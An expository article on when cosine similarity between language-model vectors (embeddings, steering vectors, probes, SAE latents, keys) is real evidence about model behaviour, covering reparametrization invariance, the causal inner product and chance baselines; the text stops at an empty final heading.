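# Cosine similarity in interpretability research and when it is evidence about a model's behaviour

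## What cosine similarity measures and what researchers infer from it

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors (lists of numbers of equal length) match. It is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, compute it for vectors taken from language models. They infer from high or low values what a model represents and, often, how it will act.

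For two vectors v and w the formula is

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

where the dot product v · w is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take v = (3, 4) and w = (4, 3). The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

Multiplying w by ten leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the formula divides by each vector's length. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) attribute the measure's popularity to the belief that a vector's direction matters more than its length, but they also show that in some models the angles are arbitrary.

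A vector that is the difference between two points does not show where those points are. The step from (0, 0) to (3, 4) is the same vector as the step from (100, 100) to (103, 104), even if a network responds differently in the two places. When the vectors are the points themselves, the cosine gives the angle between them as seen from the origin, so shifting all the points changes it. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0, but adding (10, 10) to each raises it to about 0.995. The added (10, 10) is a shared component, meaning a part common to all the vectors compared, and it raises their cosines whatever the vectors represent.

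Cosine similarity also doesn't account for context, because a given pair of vectors has only one cosine. *Context Matters* (Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bear and a bull, which people may judge similar as animals but very different as financial market terms.

### Where the vectors come from

Word embeddings are the oldest vectors in this line of work. A learning algorithm uses a large body of text to assign each word a single vector, so that words that occur together get nearby vectors. The word "bank" therefore has the same vector in a sentence about a river as in a loan agreement.

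A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, computing new vectors for each input. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one position, commonly with hundreds or thousands of entries. Each entry corresponds to one axis of the activation space, and a direction is a vector in that space with its length ignored. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* notes that vectors for seemingly independent features generally do not match single neurons or meet at right angles. A cosine somewhat above zero therefore does not prove that two concepts are related.

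Researchers build further vectors out of activations. The simplest is the difference-in-means direction: the mean activation on examples with a property, minus the mean on examples without it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, wrote 50 pairs of prompts for each of five traits, one prompt in each pair high in the trait and the other low, and averaged the 50 differences. A vector of this kind can then serve as a steering vector, which a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour:

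h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from activations. It computes w · h + b from an activation h and classifies the property as present if the result is above zero. The weights w have as many entries as the activation, so it is possible to compute their cosine with a steering vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that the two are different kinds of thing, since a steering vector is a step through activation space and probe weights are a rule for computing a number from a point in that space.

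A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network, trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, the SAE approximates the activation for an input x by

â(x) = h₁(x)d₁ + h₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. Its activation strength, hⱼ(x), is zero on most inputs, and its decoder vector, dⱼ, is what it adds when active. Suvorikova's group reserve the word "feature" for the property of the model that a latent may capture. A cosine between decoder vectors involves only the d's and omits the activation strengths. The group prove that two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never be active on the same input.

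### Five inferences

With such vectors in hand, researchers have used cosines to argue for conclusions of at least five kinds.

- Two concepts are related. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeats, on an openly available model, work that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5; among its 171 emotion vectors "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987, "joyful" and "happy" 0.977.
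- Two methods found the same direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath made this comparison between their difference-in-means vectors and the directions along which the activations varied most, and got cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, which would ordinarily count as a no.
- Two latents are one feature. Leask and colleagues, whose work Suvorikova and colleagues review, matched latents between SAEs of different sizes by the cosine of their decoder vectors.
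- One feature feeds another. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested a procedure from Laptev and colleagues that pairs a feature in a later layer with the upstream feature whose decoder vector is most similar.
- Steering one behaviour will disturb another. A change in one behaviour caused by steering another is a side effect, and Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, describe a common safety check that takes a low cosine with the model's refusal direction as a sign that steering will leave refusals alone.

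Feeding and disturbing are one-way relations, so they are hard to infer from cosine similarity, which is symmetric. As Ong and colleagues point out, the cosine of v with w equals the cosine of w with v, so it must give the same prediction for how steering thoroughness affects caution as for how steering caution affects thoroughness. Droste and colleagues add that a decoder cosine does not test whether the two features are active on the same tokens, whether one changes the other, or whether the relation depends on what the residual stream already held. They used ablation as their own check, removing a component or direction from the computation to see what changes.

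### The linear representation hypothesis

All five inferences depend on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, which is roughly the linear representation hypothesis. The speaker in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* calls the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and says he soon stopped asking whether it was true and began asking what it meant. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that the definitions do not agree.

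Some versions of the linear representation hypothesis differ in how they define a direction. In the displacement version, a concept is a constant offset, so that, for example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". In the decoding version, a concept counts as linear if a linear probe can read it. The additive version, which *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) takes as its starting point, treats an activation as a weighted sum of feature vectors, and SAEs are based on this version. A subspace version allows a concept to have several dimensions. Yao and colleagues, who separate these formulations, note that none of them requires a notion of angle. Researchers introduce angles in the evidence they offer for the hypothesis.

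Other versions differ in scope. Smith (2024) distinguished a strong hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are, and Lee and colleagues adopt this distinction. Counterexamples count against the strong version. Engels and colleagues found that transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Csordás and colleagues found that a recurrent network encoded token position in concentric layers. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because its defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore doubt that it should be called a hypothesis.

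The most mathematical version comes from Park and colleagues. They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and make three statements about the concept: all its pairs share a subspace, a linear probe can measure it, and adding a steering vector can change it. They then unite the three by choosing a special inner product, the rule that fixes lengths and angles. Under this "causal inner product", concepts that can vary independently of one another are perpendicular. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the model of next-token prediction behind the result,

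Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the vector for the text so far and γ(y) the vector for a candidate next token y. It also restates the condition of causal selectivity: moving λ(x) along the direction of one concept leaves the probabilities for other, separable concepts unchanged. Here theory does connect a right angle with the absence of side effects. But the formula describes only the last layer, and steering usually happens in the middle ones. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes a further restriction, to two-valued concepts that a pair of single tokens can express.

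Lee and colleagues propose that a testable statement of the hypothesis should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. An early study by Nanda and colleagues shows why the choice of feature matters. They trained probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it held "my" stone or "yours" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues also propose that the statement should specify whether it concerns formation (the feature can be read from the activation) or use (the model's later computation depends on it). A probe can establish formation. Most of the conclusions people want to draw from a cosine are about use, which requires an intervention to establish.

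### From a vector to its effect

What a vector does to the output depends on all the computation that follows it. Write F for that computation, from an activation h to the logits, the scores that the model gives each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For a small step along v,

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αJv

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives, for small changes, how a change in the activation changes the output. Jv is then the effect of v, and the cosine similarity between Jv and Jw is the cosine of effects.

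The cosine of two vectors can differ greatly from the cosine of their effects. Suppose an activation has two entries and the only output equals the second entry. Adding (10, 1) to the activation raises the output by 1 and adding (10, −1) lowers it by 1, although the two vectors have a cosine of 0.98. Adding either (1, 1) or (−1, 1) raises the output by 1, although these vectors are perpendicular. The two cosines agree for every pair of vectors only if the Jacobian J stretches all directions by the same factor (JᵀJ is a multiple of the identity matrix). We have little reason to expect this in real networks. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in large language models J maps many directions to zero or nearly zero, and that adding any of them to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged to a first approximation.

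J changes from one input to the next, so a vector's effect depends on the context. The approximation's error also grows roughly with the square of α, so the formula may be inaccurate for a steering vector strong enough to change a model's manner.

A change in logits may not change anything a user would notice. Researchers measure behaviour, meaning what a model outputs, at different distances from the Jacobian. Output probabilities are the closest. Scored answers, such as the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model picks a given option, are further away. Free text is the furthest, and it needs a grader. Venkatesh and Kurapath used ready-made classifiers, and Ong and colleagues had a separate language model rate each text from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. If steering raises a word's probability from 1% to 2% while another word stays at 90%, measuring output probabilities would show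 a doubling, but the most likely text would stay the same.

### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim a cosine similarity can support is that two vectors are close in direction. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic, but the vectors are estimates that depend on the prompts and layer used. The 0.987 for "afraid" and "scared", for example, comes from layer 31 of one model after a cleaning step. The claim fails if new prompts for the same two concepts, or an SAE retrained from a different random initialization, give vectors that are no longer close.

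To claim that the closeness exceeds chance, a researcher needs a null distribution, meaning the values that the measure takes when the claimed relation is absent. Even a high cosine may barely differ from these values. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), activations from a one-billion-parameter Llama model had a mean cosine of 0.940 when two sets of texts conveyed the same emotion, and 0.938 when they conveyed different ones. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model the figures were 0.887 and 0.780, so the 0.887 is better evidence than the 0.940, though with four short scenarios per domain the comparison is only exploratory. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) builds its null distribution by shuffling the emotion labels and repeating the whole fit, and requires the real value to exceed the shuffled average by more than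 two standard deviations. A cosine well inside the null distribution does not support the claim, and a null distribution that keeps the shared component will often include cosines that seemed high on their own.

The next claim is that intervening on a vector has the effect suggested by its closeness to another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measures alignment and transfer separately, computing alignment as a cosine and measuring transfer by steering one behaviour and scoring another. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matches the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents to tokens by their cosine with the model's token embeddings, which suggests that each latent promotes its token. Ablation lowered the token's logit for 88.3% of 2,872 such latents, and the logit changed by more than 0.1 for 69.7%. This is decent evidence for the direction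 of the effect but weaker evidence for its size. The claim would have failed if the logits had not changed, if most had risen, or if removing a random vector of the same length had lowered them as much. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how the first of these failures can occur. An SAE can learn a decoder vector with exactly the right direction while its encoder almost never activates the latent, which leaves nothing to ablate.

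The strongest claim is that closeness predicts behaviour in cases not yet examined. Anyone who checks a cosine instead of running the experiment relies on this claim. Testing it requires fixing the prediction first, then measuring behaviours that were not used to make it. Ong and colleagues did this in three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, leaving out one behaviour at a time, and the plain cosine accounted for at most 19% of the variation in the held-out effects. Their preprint does not establish whether the same is true of much larger models. A prediction from cosine similarity may also add nothing to a simpler one. In the same experiments, the size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour was being measured, so someone who knew only which behaviours shift easily could have ranked many of the effects by size without seeing a steering vector. Cosine similarity is useful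 for prediction only if it improves on that baseline.

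## Whether the angle is a property of the model

Many different sets of weights make a network compute exactly the same outputs. If switching from one such set to another changes the cosine between two vectors, the cosine is not a fact about what the model does. Recommender systems are the simplest example because their predictions are dot products.

### Matrix factorization

The recommender systems that Steck and colleagues analysed learn a short vector for each user and each item, and predict the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (2, 1). The predicted scores are 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. Multiplying the first entry of every film vector by 3 and dividing the first entry of every user vector by 3 changes the angle between the films but leaves all the scores the same. Rescaling the second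 entry instead also changes the angle without changing the scores.

| Rescaling of the films | Film vectors | User vector | Predicted scores | Cosine between the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First entry × 3 | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Second entry × 3 | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The model approximates X, a table of which users chose which items, by XABᵀ. The rows of B are the item vectors and the rows of XA are the user vectors. For any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves the predictions XABᵀ unchanged.

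Whether training picks out one scaling depends on how it penalizes large weights. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives. Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and μ sets the strength of the penalty:

joint penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + μ‖ABᵀ‖²

separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + μ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

In the joint penalty, A and B occur only as the product ABᵀ, so the scaling D cancels and every scaling is equally good. With separate penalties, D does not cancel. If p is the sum of squares of one column of XA and q is that of the matching column of B, then multiplying the column of XA by d and dividing the column of B by d changes their share of the penalty to d²p + q/d². This is smallest at a single positive d, where the two terms are equal. Rotating A and B together leaves both objectives unchanged, but it does not change the cosines either.

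The joint penalty is an ordinary choice. In linear models it is equivalent to dropout on the inputs (randomly blanking some of them during training), and Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which it predicted held-out data better than the separate penalties did, even though its cosines are arbitrary. In the extreme case where the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one choice of D makes every item perpendicular to every other, and another gives a quite different pattern of similarities. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and found that three moderate rescalings of the same trained model produced very different similarities between items. Separate penalties give unique similarities, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best ones for capturing meaning.

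In an unrefereed reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) attributes the problem to the training objective rather than the cosine. If training holds every item vector at length 1, the vectors can't be rescaled in ways that change their lengths. Normalizing them afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because training has already fixed a scaling.

Contrary to Bouhsine's proof, some rescalings do keep the lengths at 1. The two films, for example, are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) at length 1. Multiplying their first entries by √1.5 and their second entries by √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but now have a cosine of 0.5. Such exceptions disappear with many items in varied positions, so the practical advice is sound for models trained on normalized vectors, such as the image-and-text model CLIP. It is little help with a language model, whose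 token scores are dot products with vectors of unrestricted length.

### Queries and keys

Transformers contain products of the same kind. An attention head, the component that moves information between token positions, computes a query vector q at one position and key vectors k at that position and the earlier ones. It obtains them by multiplying the normalized residual stream by the weight matrices W_Q and W_K. The dot product q · k then determines how much the head draws from each position. Yao and colleagues point out that for any invertible matrix Λ one can replace W_Q by ΛW_Q and W_K by Λ⁻ᵀW_K (the inverse of Λ, transposed) without changing a single score:

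(Λq) · (Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀk = q · k

Queries and keys are related in the same way as users and films. The weights can be changed so that two keys with a cosine of 0 have a cosine of 0.8 or −0.8 instead, without changing the model's output. Cosines between residual stream vectors stay the same, because the head still adds the same vectors to the stream.

Yao and colleagues generalize this into a test. If a quantity can change while the model's function stays the same, it is a property of the particular weights and not of the function. They also classify changes of coordinates by what they preserve. An affine change, h′ = Ah + t with any invertible A, maps straight lines to straight lines but doesn't in general preserve angles. A similarity is the special case A = sQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection and s is a positive number. It preserves the angles between directions, and if s = 1 it also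 preserves lengths. A cosine between directions can therefore be a property of the function only where every function-preserving change of coordinates is a similarity, which is not the case for keys.

Many current models use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. Λ must then be compatible with these rotations, but each pair can still have its own rotation and scale. A head with 128 entries would have 64 independent scale factors, so the cosines between its keys are still arbitrary.

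This has a practical consequence for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by using the cosines between stored keys to decide which tokens to discard. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that it works. They object to explaining its success by the geometry of the keys, since two sets of weights that compute the same function can make it discard different tokens. In place of the cosine they propose a distance:

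d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂)

Here Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries that occur. The squared distance is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. Λ cancels out because the queries transform inversely to the keys.

### Rotations of the residual stream

All layers share the residual stream, so a change of coordinates there must apply to the whole network. *ARO* (2026) notes that the embeddings, every layer and the output head must all use the same rotation. Each matrix that writes to the stream then includes the rotation, each matrix that reads from it includes the inverse, and the two cancel. Because the rotation is shared, it also preserves cosines between vectors from different layers.

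Later weights could not undo an arbitrary invertible matrix applied to the residual stream, because a transformer normalizes the stream before each layer uses it. RMSNorm, the common form of normalization, divides an activation by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that rotating an activation before or after the division gives the same result because rotation preserves length. Stretching an activation along one axis can change its length, so the order matters. For example, ignoring constant factors, multiplying the first entry by 3 before normalizing leaves the normalized forms of (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same but moves that of (1, 1) from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.95, 0.32). No later weight matrix can correct (1, 1) while leaving the other two unchanged. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) restricts its argument about equivalent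 networks to orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) for the same reason.

The gains can limit which rotations leave the model's behaviour unchanged, because a rotation mixes entries that have different gains. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that when distinct gains are left in place, the only rotations and reflections that preserve behaviour are those that reorder entries and flip their signs. If we first multiply the gains into the weight matrices that follow, every rotation preserves behaviour, and angles stay the same in both cases.

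Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so an arbitrary rotation no longer leaves the model's output unchanged. The network can be rewritten to remove this restriction, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the formula. It splits LayerNorm into a subtraction of the mean followed by RMSNorm, then folds the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices.

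LayerNorm discards the mean of a vector's entries, so adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream changes nothing downstream. It does change the cosines between vectors, because it gives them a shared component. Subtracting each vector's mean from its entries before computing the cosine removes the problem.

With that correction, cosines between residual-stream directions pass the test that key cosines fail. However, the test covers only the rewritings of a single network that its architecture permits. Two networks can behave alike without being rewritings of each other, and the argument does not show that their angles must match.

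### Probes and steering vectors

A change of coordinates transforms a probe differently from a steering vector. If h becomes Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, because it is a difference between activations. The probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw to keep w · h, and so the probe's output, the same. If both vectors are (1, 1) and A multiplies the first entry by 3, the steering vector becomes (3, 1) and the probe becomes (1/3, 1). Their cosine drops from 1 to 0.6, but their dot product, which is how much adding v raises the probe's score, stays at 2.

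Under a rotation, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so the probe and the steering vector turn together. The cosine between them is therefore well defined on the residual stream but not for keys. Bhalla and colleagues have used a probe's weights as a steering vector. Yao and colleagues conclude that this substitution needs a fixed scale as well as fixed angles. If every activation doubles in size, the steering vector has to double too, but the probe's weights have to halve. Researchers can set the scale by hand, for instance by normalizing the probe and choosing the steering strength based on how widely activations vary along it.

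### The causal inner product

The problem returns in full at the end of the network, where the next-token probabilities depend only on the dot products λ(x) · γ(y) of the text's vector λ(x) with each token's unembedding vector γ(y). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* notes that multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every λ(x) by A⁻ᵀ, leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

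Real networks have at least a diagonal version of this freedom. If one gain of the final normalization is multiplied by 3 and the matching entry of every unembedding vector is divided by 3, the output stays the same. These scale factors correspond to the matrix D of the recommender system. Models that reuse their unembedding vectors as input embeddings are an exception, because the change would also alter the input. In other models, behaviour does not determine the ordinary cosine between the unembedding vectors of "king" and "queen".

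Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, responded by choosing a different inner product. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, counting each token in the vocabulary once, its usual form is

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

This is the same as whitening the vectors and then taking an ordinary dot product. Whitening multiplies the vectors by Σ^(−1/2) so that their entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Stretching the vectors also changes Σ, and its inverse cancels the effect of the stretch on the inner product. For example, if a vocabulary has four tokens at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), Σ is the identity matrix and the inner product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0. If we multiply all the first entries by 3, Σ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and the inner product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is still 9/9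 − 1 = 0.

Park and colleagues want independently variable, or "causally separable", concepts to be perpendicular. A word's gender and its language are an example: one can go from "king" to "queen" or from "king" to "roi". Let γ_W be the direction shared by the differences between word pairs for a concept W. The theory then supplies a steering vector for the concept, λ_W = Σ⁻¹γ_W. A little algebra shows what perpendicularity means here:

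γ_Wᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ_Z = λ_Wᵀ Σ λ_Z

The right-hand side is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between each token's scores under λ_W and λ_Z. It is zero when the two scores are uncorrelated. Using Σ⁻¹ to represent causal separability therefore assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, with a rare word fragment counting as much as "the". It also requires word pairs that isolate a concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* points out that such pairs are ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and place in a deck of cards.

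Some evidence suggests that the choice of inner product matters. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on unembedding vectors with and without whitening, and the latents had no coherent meaning without it. This evidence is mostly examples for single words, and it bears on whether whitening is useful in general, not on whether right angles correspond to separate concepts.

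In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested the right angles more directly. They took 28 contrasts between pairs of eight European languages, such as English to French, in three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Under the causal inner product, most contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular.

Near-perpendicularity alone is weak evidence. The sequel by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, obtained similar results from random data. They argue that the sequel's right angles appear practically everywhere in high-dimensional spaces, including where the theory gives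 no reason for them. Whitening can contribute to this. The rescaling that made every item in the recommender system perpendicular to every other was a form of whitening, and it erased all the similarities because the vectors had as many entries as there were items. Language models have far more tokens than vector entries, so whitening does not force exact right angles between token vectors, but it still brings them closer to perpendicular.

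Marinov and colleagues acknowledge the objection and focus on the exceptions. Overlap was larger between contrasts involving related languages, and German overlapped with capitalization, which fits because German capitalizes its nouns. A purely generic effect would not produce this pattern, but shared spelling could, and they note that short words in one language also occur as fragments of words in another. When they added the steering vectors, the log-odds of the target words shifted in the expected direction, but the generated text changed little. Whether whitened cosines predict side effects better than plain ones would need a separate test.

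### What training adds

One could reply that training produces only one of these equivalent networks, and that its angles may be informative even if the others would have done the same job. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry is a real fact about the trained weights, but they ask for evidence that it recurs across random seeds and training runs before anyone attributes it to more than that one run.

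Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, gives some reason to expect regularity. It resembles the separate penalties that fix the scaling of a recommender system. Applied to W_Q and W_K separately, it should favour one balance between queries and keys, up to a rotation. Steck and colleagues, however, expect the mixture of penalties in different layers of a deep network to make the scaling even harder to understand, although their own results cover only linear models.

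*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) offers more direct evidence about the residual stream. It proposes that transformers with the same architecture, trained from different random starts, compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream. If that is right, angles between directions in the stream will repeat from run to run. The experiments range from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about models a thousand times larger. Even at this size, the activations matched after rotation but the weights did not, because several settings of a component's weights gave the same outputs for the same inputs. Stable angles between activations would therefore not guarantee stable angles between weight vectors.

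Regularity across runs can also come from the training procedure. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites findings that Adam, an optimizer that scales its updates separately for each weight, makes some axes of the residual stream special during training, although the architecture favours none. A rotation would hide those axes without changing any output. A cosine that recurs in every run might likewise reflect a shared optimizer.

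### From angles to effects

Even if the vectors come from the residual stream and their angle is the same in every run, the angle can still be a poor guide to their effects on the output. The earlier vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) had a cosine of 0.98 but opposite effects, because the output depended only on the second entry. If the output instead depends only on the first entry, (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same effect despite a cosine of −0.8. In both pairs, the entry that dominates the cosine does not affect the output. Rotating the coordinates does not help, because it changes neither the cosines nor the effects.

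The cosine of effects avoids this by comparing the output changes Jv and Jw:

cos(Jv, Jw) = vᵀJᵀJw / (‖Jv‖ ‖Jw‖)

For the first pair J is the row (0, 1) and the formula gives −1. For the second J is (1, 0) and it gives 1. The cosine of effects also needs no argument about permitted rotations. If h becomes Ah, then v becomes Av and J becomes JA⁻¹, so

(JA⁻¹)(Av) = Jv

for every invertible A. It is as well defined for keys as for the residual stream.

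Several of the remedies proposed for arbitrary cosines compare vectors by their effects. Steck and colleagues suggest comparing users by the rows of XABᵀ, which are their predicted scores for all items, instead of by their learned vectors. Because that model is linear, the cosine between two rows is exactly a cosine of effects. Similarly, the distance between keys that Yao and colleagues propose measures the change in attention scores.

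Under the causal inner product, the cosine of two concepts is the cosine between their steering vectors' effects on the logits, with the mean removed. Adding λ_W to λ(x) changes the logit of each token y by λ_W · γ(y), and adding λ_Z changes it by λ_Z · γ(y). Subtracting each vector's mean change from its list of changes doesn't affect the probabilities, and the dot product of the two resulting lists is λ_WᵀΣλ_Z times the number of tokens. This is how a right angle at the last layer can carry information about side effects. For a vector added in the middle of the network, J includes all the layers between that point and the logits, which Σ does not include.

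Computing the cosine of effects does not require the full matrix J. Running the model with and without a small step αv, and dividing the difference in logits by α, gives a good approximation to Jv. Choosing how to average over inputs and weight the tokens is harder. J differs between inputs, so a vector that raises a logit on half the prompts and lowers it on the rest can have an average effect near zero, and averaging before taking the cosine would hide those opposing effects. If all tokens have equal weight, small changes to thousands of improbable tokens can outweigh a change to the "yes" and "no" that a researcher cares about. If the researcher tracks only a single number, such as the difference between those two logits, the cosine of effects is either 1 or −1, or undefined when a vector has no first-order effect.

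The measure also ignores size, so an effect of 0.01 and an effect of 10 in the same direction have a cosine of 1. Like the plain cosine, it is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two behaviours disturbs the other more. That requires comparing the sizes of the particular output changes.

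## What value to expect by chance

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. To see why, fix one direction and choose the other at random, with every direction equally likely. Rotation doesn't change the cosine, so we can turn the axes until the fixed direction lies along the first one. The cosine is then the first entry of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's d entries add up to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/d. Each entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For an activation with 4,096 entries, a common size in models of about 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

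The exact density of the cosine z between two random vectors with d entries is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2). *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives this and notes that with 768 entries, more than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108. Researchers often judge steering vectors by the same formula. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) puts the standard deviation at 0.016 for activations with 4,096 entries and 0.020 for those with 2,560. A cosine of 0.05 is about 3.2 standard deviations from zero with 4,096 entries and about 2.5 with 2,560.

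The cosine expected between uniformly random directions is usually the wrong baseline, because vectors computed from a network are not spread evenly over all directions. Unrelated vectors can have cosines of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for reasons that have nothing to do with their meaning.

### Variance in few dimensions

Activations vary much more along some axes than along others. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular axes, ordered by variance, along which the activations are uncorrelated. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along these axes, the participation ratio is

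PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

The participation ratio is k when k axes share the variance equally and the rest have none, so it ranges from 1, when one axis has all the variance, to d, when all d axes have equal variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of rank, because shrinking one of those k variances lowers the ratio gradually.

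The participation ratio replaces d in the chance formula. Take two independent vectors v and w with mean zero and these variances. Their dot product is a sum of d uncorrelated terms vᵢwᵢ, each with mean zero and variance λᵢ², so its standard deviation is √(λ₁² + … + λ_d²). The average squared length of each vector is λ₁ + … + λ_d. If the lengths do not vary much, dividing one by the other gives

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ 1/√PR

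If the participation ratio is 50, the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors is about 0.14, even if the vectors have 4,096 entries. A cosine of 0.25 is then less than two standard deviations from zero. It would be sixteen standard deviations from zero if the standard deviation were calculated from the number of entries, as 1/√4,096.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, calculated both baselines for one result. In five of seven families of open models, they found that the vector a layer adds to the residual stream tends to point partly against the one the previous layer added, with an average cosine of about −0.2. They count a cosine of −0.1 or lower as an instance of this pattern. For random directions in Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream vectors have 4,096 entries, a cosine of −0.1 would be about six standard deviations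 below zero. When they instead drew the two vectors independently from the layers' actual outputs, a typical instance of the pattern was only about three standard deviations from the value expected by chance.

Even the second baseline assumes that the two layers are independent, but each layer's input includes the previous layer's output. Patrawala and colleagues therefore rely more on other evidence. In one model, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. Changing the strength of one layer's output also changed how strongly the next layer opposed it.

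*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) subtracts the mean vector before computing the participation ratio, because the mean would otherwise dominate the result. A small sample also distorts the ratio by making the variances look more uneven than they are. With 1,000 samples of 4,096 entries each, a perfectly even distribution gives a ratio of about 800 instead of 4,096. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) accounts for this by comparing its data with artificial data that has the same number of samples and dimensions.

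### A common mean

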